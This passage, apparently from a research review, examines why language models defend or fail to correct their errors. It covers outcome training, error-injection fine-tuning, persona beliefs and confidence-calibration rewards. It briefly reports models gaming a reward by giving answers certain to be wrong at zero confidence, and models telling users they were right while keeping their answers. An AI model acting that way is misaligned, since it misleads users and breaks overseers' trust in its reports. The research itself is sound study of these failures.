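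That figure overstates how often the model repeats itself, because it leaves out problems that the model solved by changing its answer. But the researchers also compared other models before and after outcome training, and the share of distinct answers fell in every case. It fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in a model with 32 billion parameters and from 38.0% to 15.4% in one with 1.5 billion.

Liu and colleagues explain this as a result of outcome training concentrating probability on a few answers. The chance that two independent attempts give the same answer is the sum of the squared probabilities. If a model gives five answers a probability of 20% each, two attempts match 20% of the time. If training raises one answer to 80% and leaves 5% for each of the others, they match 65% of the time. The model repeats itself because one answer has become more probable, which doesn't require any tendency to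 defend what it said.

The researchers then changed the training so that the model could make several attempts at each problem, with "try again" after every wrong one. They also added a penalty for repetition:

penalty = λ × (1 − distinct answers / attempts)

λ sets the strength of the penalty. A model that gives two different answers in five attempts is penalized 0.6λ, and one that never repeats an answer is not penalized. During training, the share of distinct answers rose from 80% to over 90%. Training over several attempts also raised the success rate by up to 14% compared with ordinary outcome training.

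This is some of the most direct evidence that the reward affects how a model responds to being told it is wrong. Ordinary outcome training gives a model no practice at second attempts while making it more confident in its first. But the new training may have taught the model to change its answer after any objection, because it was told "try again" only after a wrong answer. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, so they couldn't have detected this. The benefit is also disputed. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) used a similar message and found little benefit.

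### Planted errors and real ones

If models fail to correct themselves because they have seen too few corrections, training them on more should help. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. The researchers planted errors in a fifth of the worked solutions used for training and followed each error with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They excluded the errors from the training objective, so the models were trained to recognise and fix errors but not to make them.

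The planted errors in multiplication were realistic. A set of 10,000 generated for a given step included the exact error a model had made at least 95% of the time. But the models learned to correct mainly the planted errors. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of the errors made by a version trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, the Gemma model's rates were 83% and 20%. The training raised accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on multiplication and by about 10 on Sudoku, where one of the three models didn't improve.

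Models often failed to correct errors even after recognising them. In multiplication, the Qwen model announced a mistake after 78% of the real errors but corrected only 40% of them. Sometimes it wrote "Ah! I made a mistake" and then repeated the same wrong step. Similarly, OLMo 2 told users they were right but kept its answer. Teaching a model to say it was wrong seems easier than teaching it to find the right answer.

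A model may catch a planted error but miss one it made itself, even if both consist of exactly the same digits. A model's own errors occur where it assigns a high probability to the wrong step, so it may repeat the mistake when it checks. This fits the idea that models defend some errors because they take them to be true.

Given this result, the 76.0% reduction in Tsui's fine-tuning experiment may not carry over to errors that the Llama model makes itself, since Tsui measured improvement only on planted errors. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because Tsui used a larger model and more varied examples, in which a reasoning model had corrected its own mistakes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues think reinforcement learning works better because it lets a model practise on its own errors, though they didn't run that comparison.

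### Reactions to everyday setbacks

Training text that contains no arguments about facts can still change how a model responds to criticism. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from a theory in psychotherapy that a belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes many different reactions. They had GPT-4o write roughly 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, as someone who holds that belief. They did the same for the belief of being capable and for four other beliefs, and trained a separate version of each model on each set.

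The researchers then told the "incapable" and "capable" versions that their answers to mathematics problems were wrong. The incapable versions were 9.2 to 13.9 percentage points more likely to stop trying. They also chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often on factual questions that both versions could answer correctly.

The effect on whether models changed their answers was much less consistent. After pushback, the incapable version of Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer more often than the capable one, by 11 to 47 points in three training runs. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the difference was about zero. Llama also changed its answers more often after training on the belief that it was worthless or unlovable than after training on the opposite belief. A generally negative outlook may therefore matter more than doubts about ability.

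These results support the idea that a model's response to criticism depends partly on the character it plays. The training examples described how a person reacts to setbacks, and at least some of the models then reacted to their own mistakes in a similar way. In three of four models, describing the belief in a prompt also made the model more likely to stop, so those models could already play such a character before the extra training.

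The study compares a model trained to doubt itself with one trained to believe in itself. Either could differ from an ordinary assistant, so the comparison doesn't show that a model with a confident character defends its errors. The reported figures also don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so a model that changes its answer after pushback could be correcting an error or abandoning a right answer.

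### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reward models tend to favour confident text, while a checker that looks only at the answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a term that rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

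c − (q − c)²

A wrong answer stated with a confidence of 0.9 receives a reward of −0.81, while the same answer at 0.3 receives −0.09. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence equals p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its real chance of being right. For an answer with a 30% chance, reporting 30% confidence earns 0.09 on average, while reporting 90% earns about −0.27.

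The researchers trained the same Qwen base model separately with this reward and with the ordinary 1-or-0 reward. They supplied background passages with the questions but removed some of the relevant ones, so that the model wouldn't always have the information needed to answer. Accuracy was nearly equal, at 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with the ordinary one. But the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with the ordinary one.

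*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a smaller Qwen model, with calibration errors of 0.04 and 0.36 on questions of medium difficulty. Another version was trained on a reward labelled only as the Brier score, which is the squared gap between confidence and correctness. It had almost no calibration error but got none of these questions right, presumably because it learned to give answers certain to be wrong and report no confidence in them. A reward for admitting uncertainty therefore has to reward right answers too.

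No one challenged the models' answers in these experiments. If a model accurately gives its answer only a 30% chance of being right, that is a good reason to concede when someone challenges it, but the model might still argue. Researchers could test this by challenging the answers of the two models that Damani and colleagues trained and comparing how often each model changes its right answers and its wrong ones.

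### Why a successful fix need not reveal the cause

The model was already badly calibrated before it was trained with the 1-or-0 reward. The base model's calibration error on the same questions was 0.53, and training with that reward lowered it to 0.37. The new reward therefore corrected a fault that the 1-or-0 reward hadn't created. On other kinds of question, the 1-or-0 reward made calibration somewhat worse, raising the error from 0.40 to 0.46, so the cause can vary with the task even in one model.

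A fix that reduces the blind spot doesn't necessarily reveal its cause either, because several different changes reduce it. Tsui did so with new training data, by adding the single word "Wait", and by changing the model's internal activity. Training on corrections might work because it supplies what earlier training left out, or because it compensates for a fault that arose in some other way.

A better test of the cause would vary both suspects, the training data and the reward, from the start. Researchers could prepare two sets of example conversations with the same questions and train a copy of one base model on each set. In one set, the assistant would sometimes make a mistake and concede when the user objected, while in the other it would never make a mistake. Both sets would include users who wrongly object to correct answers, so that the models couldn't learn to concede every time.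 The researchers would then continue training two copies of each model, one with each of two rewards that differ only in how they score admissions of error, which would give four models.

If the models trained without concessions defended their errors under both rewards and the models trained with concessions didn't, the example conversations would be responsible. If the behaviour changed with the reward, regardless of which examples the model had seen, that would support the reward account. If all four models defended their errors about as often as the base model, the behaviour probably came from pretraining or from something simpler, such as not knowing the right answer. Even a clear result would apply only to that base model and those rewards. To explain why a commercial chatbot defends its errors, researchers would also need to know what its developer had trained it on and rewarded it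 for.
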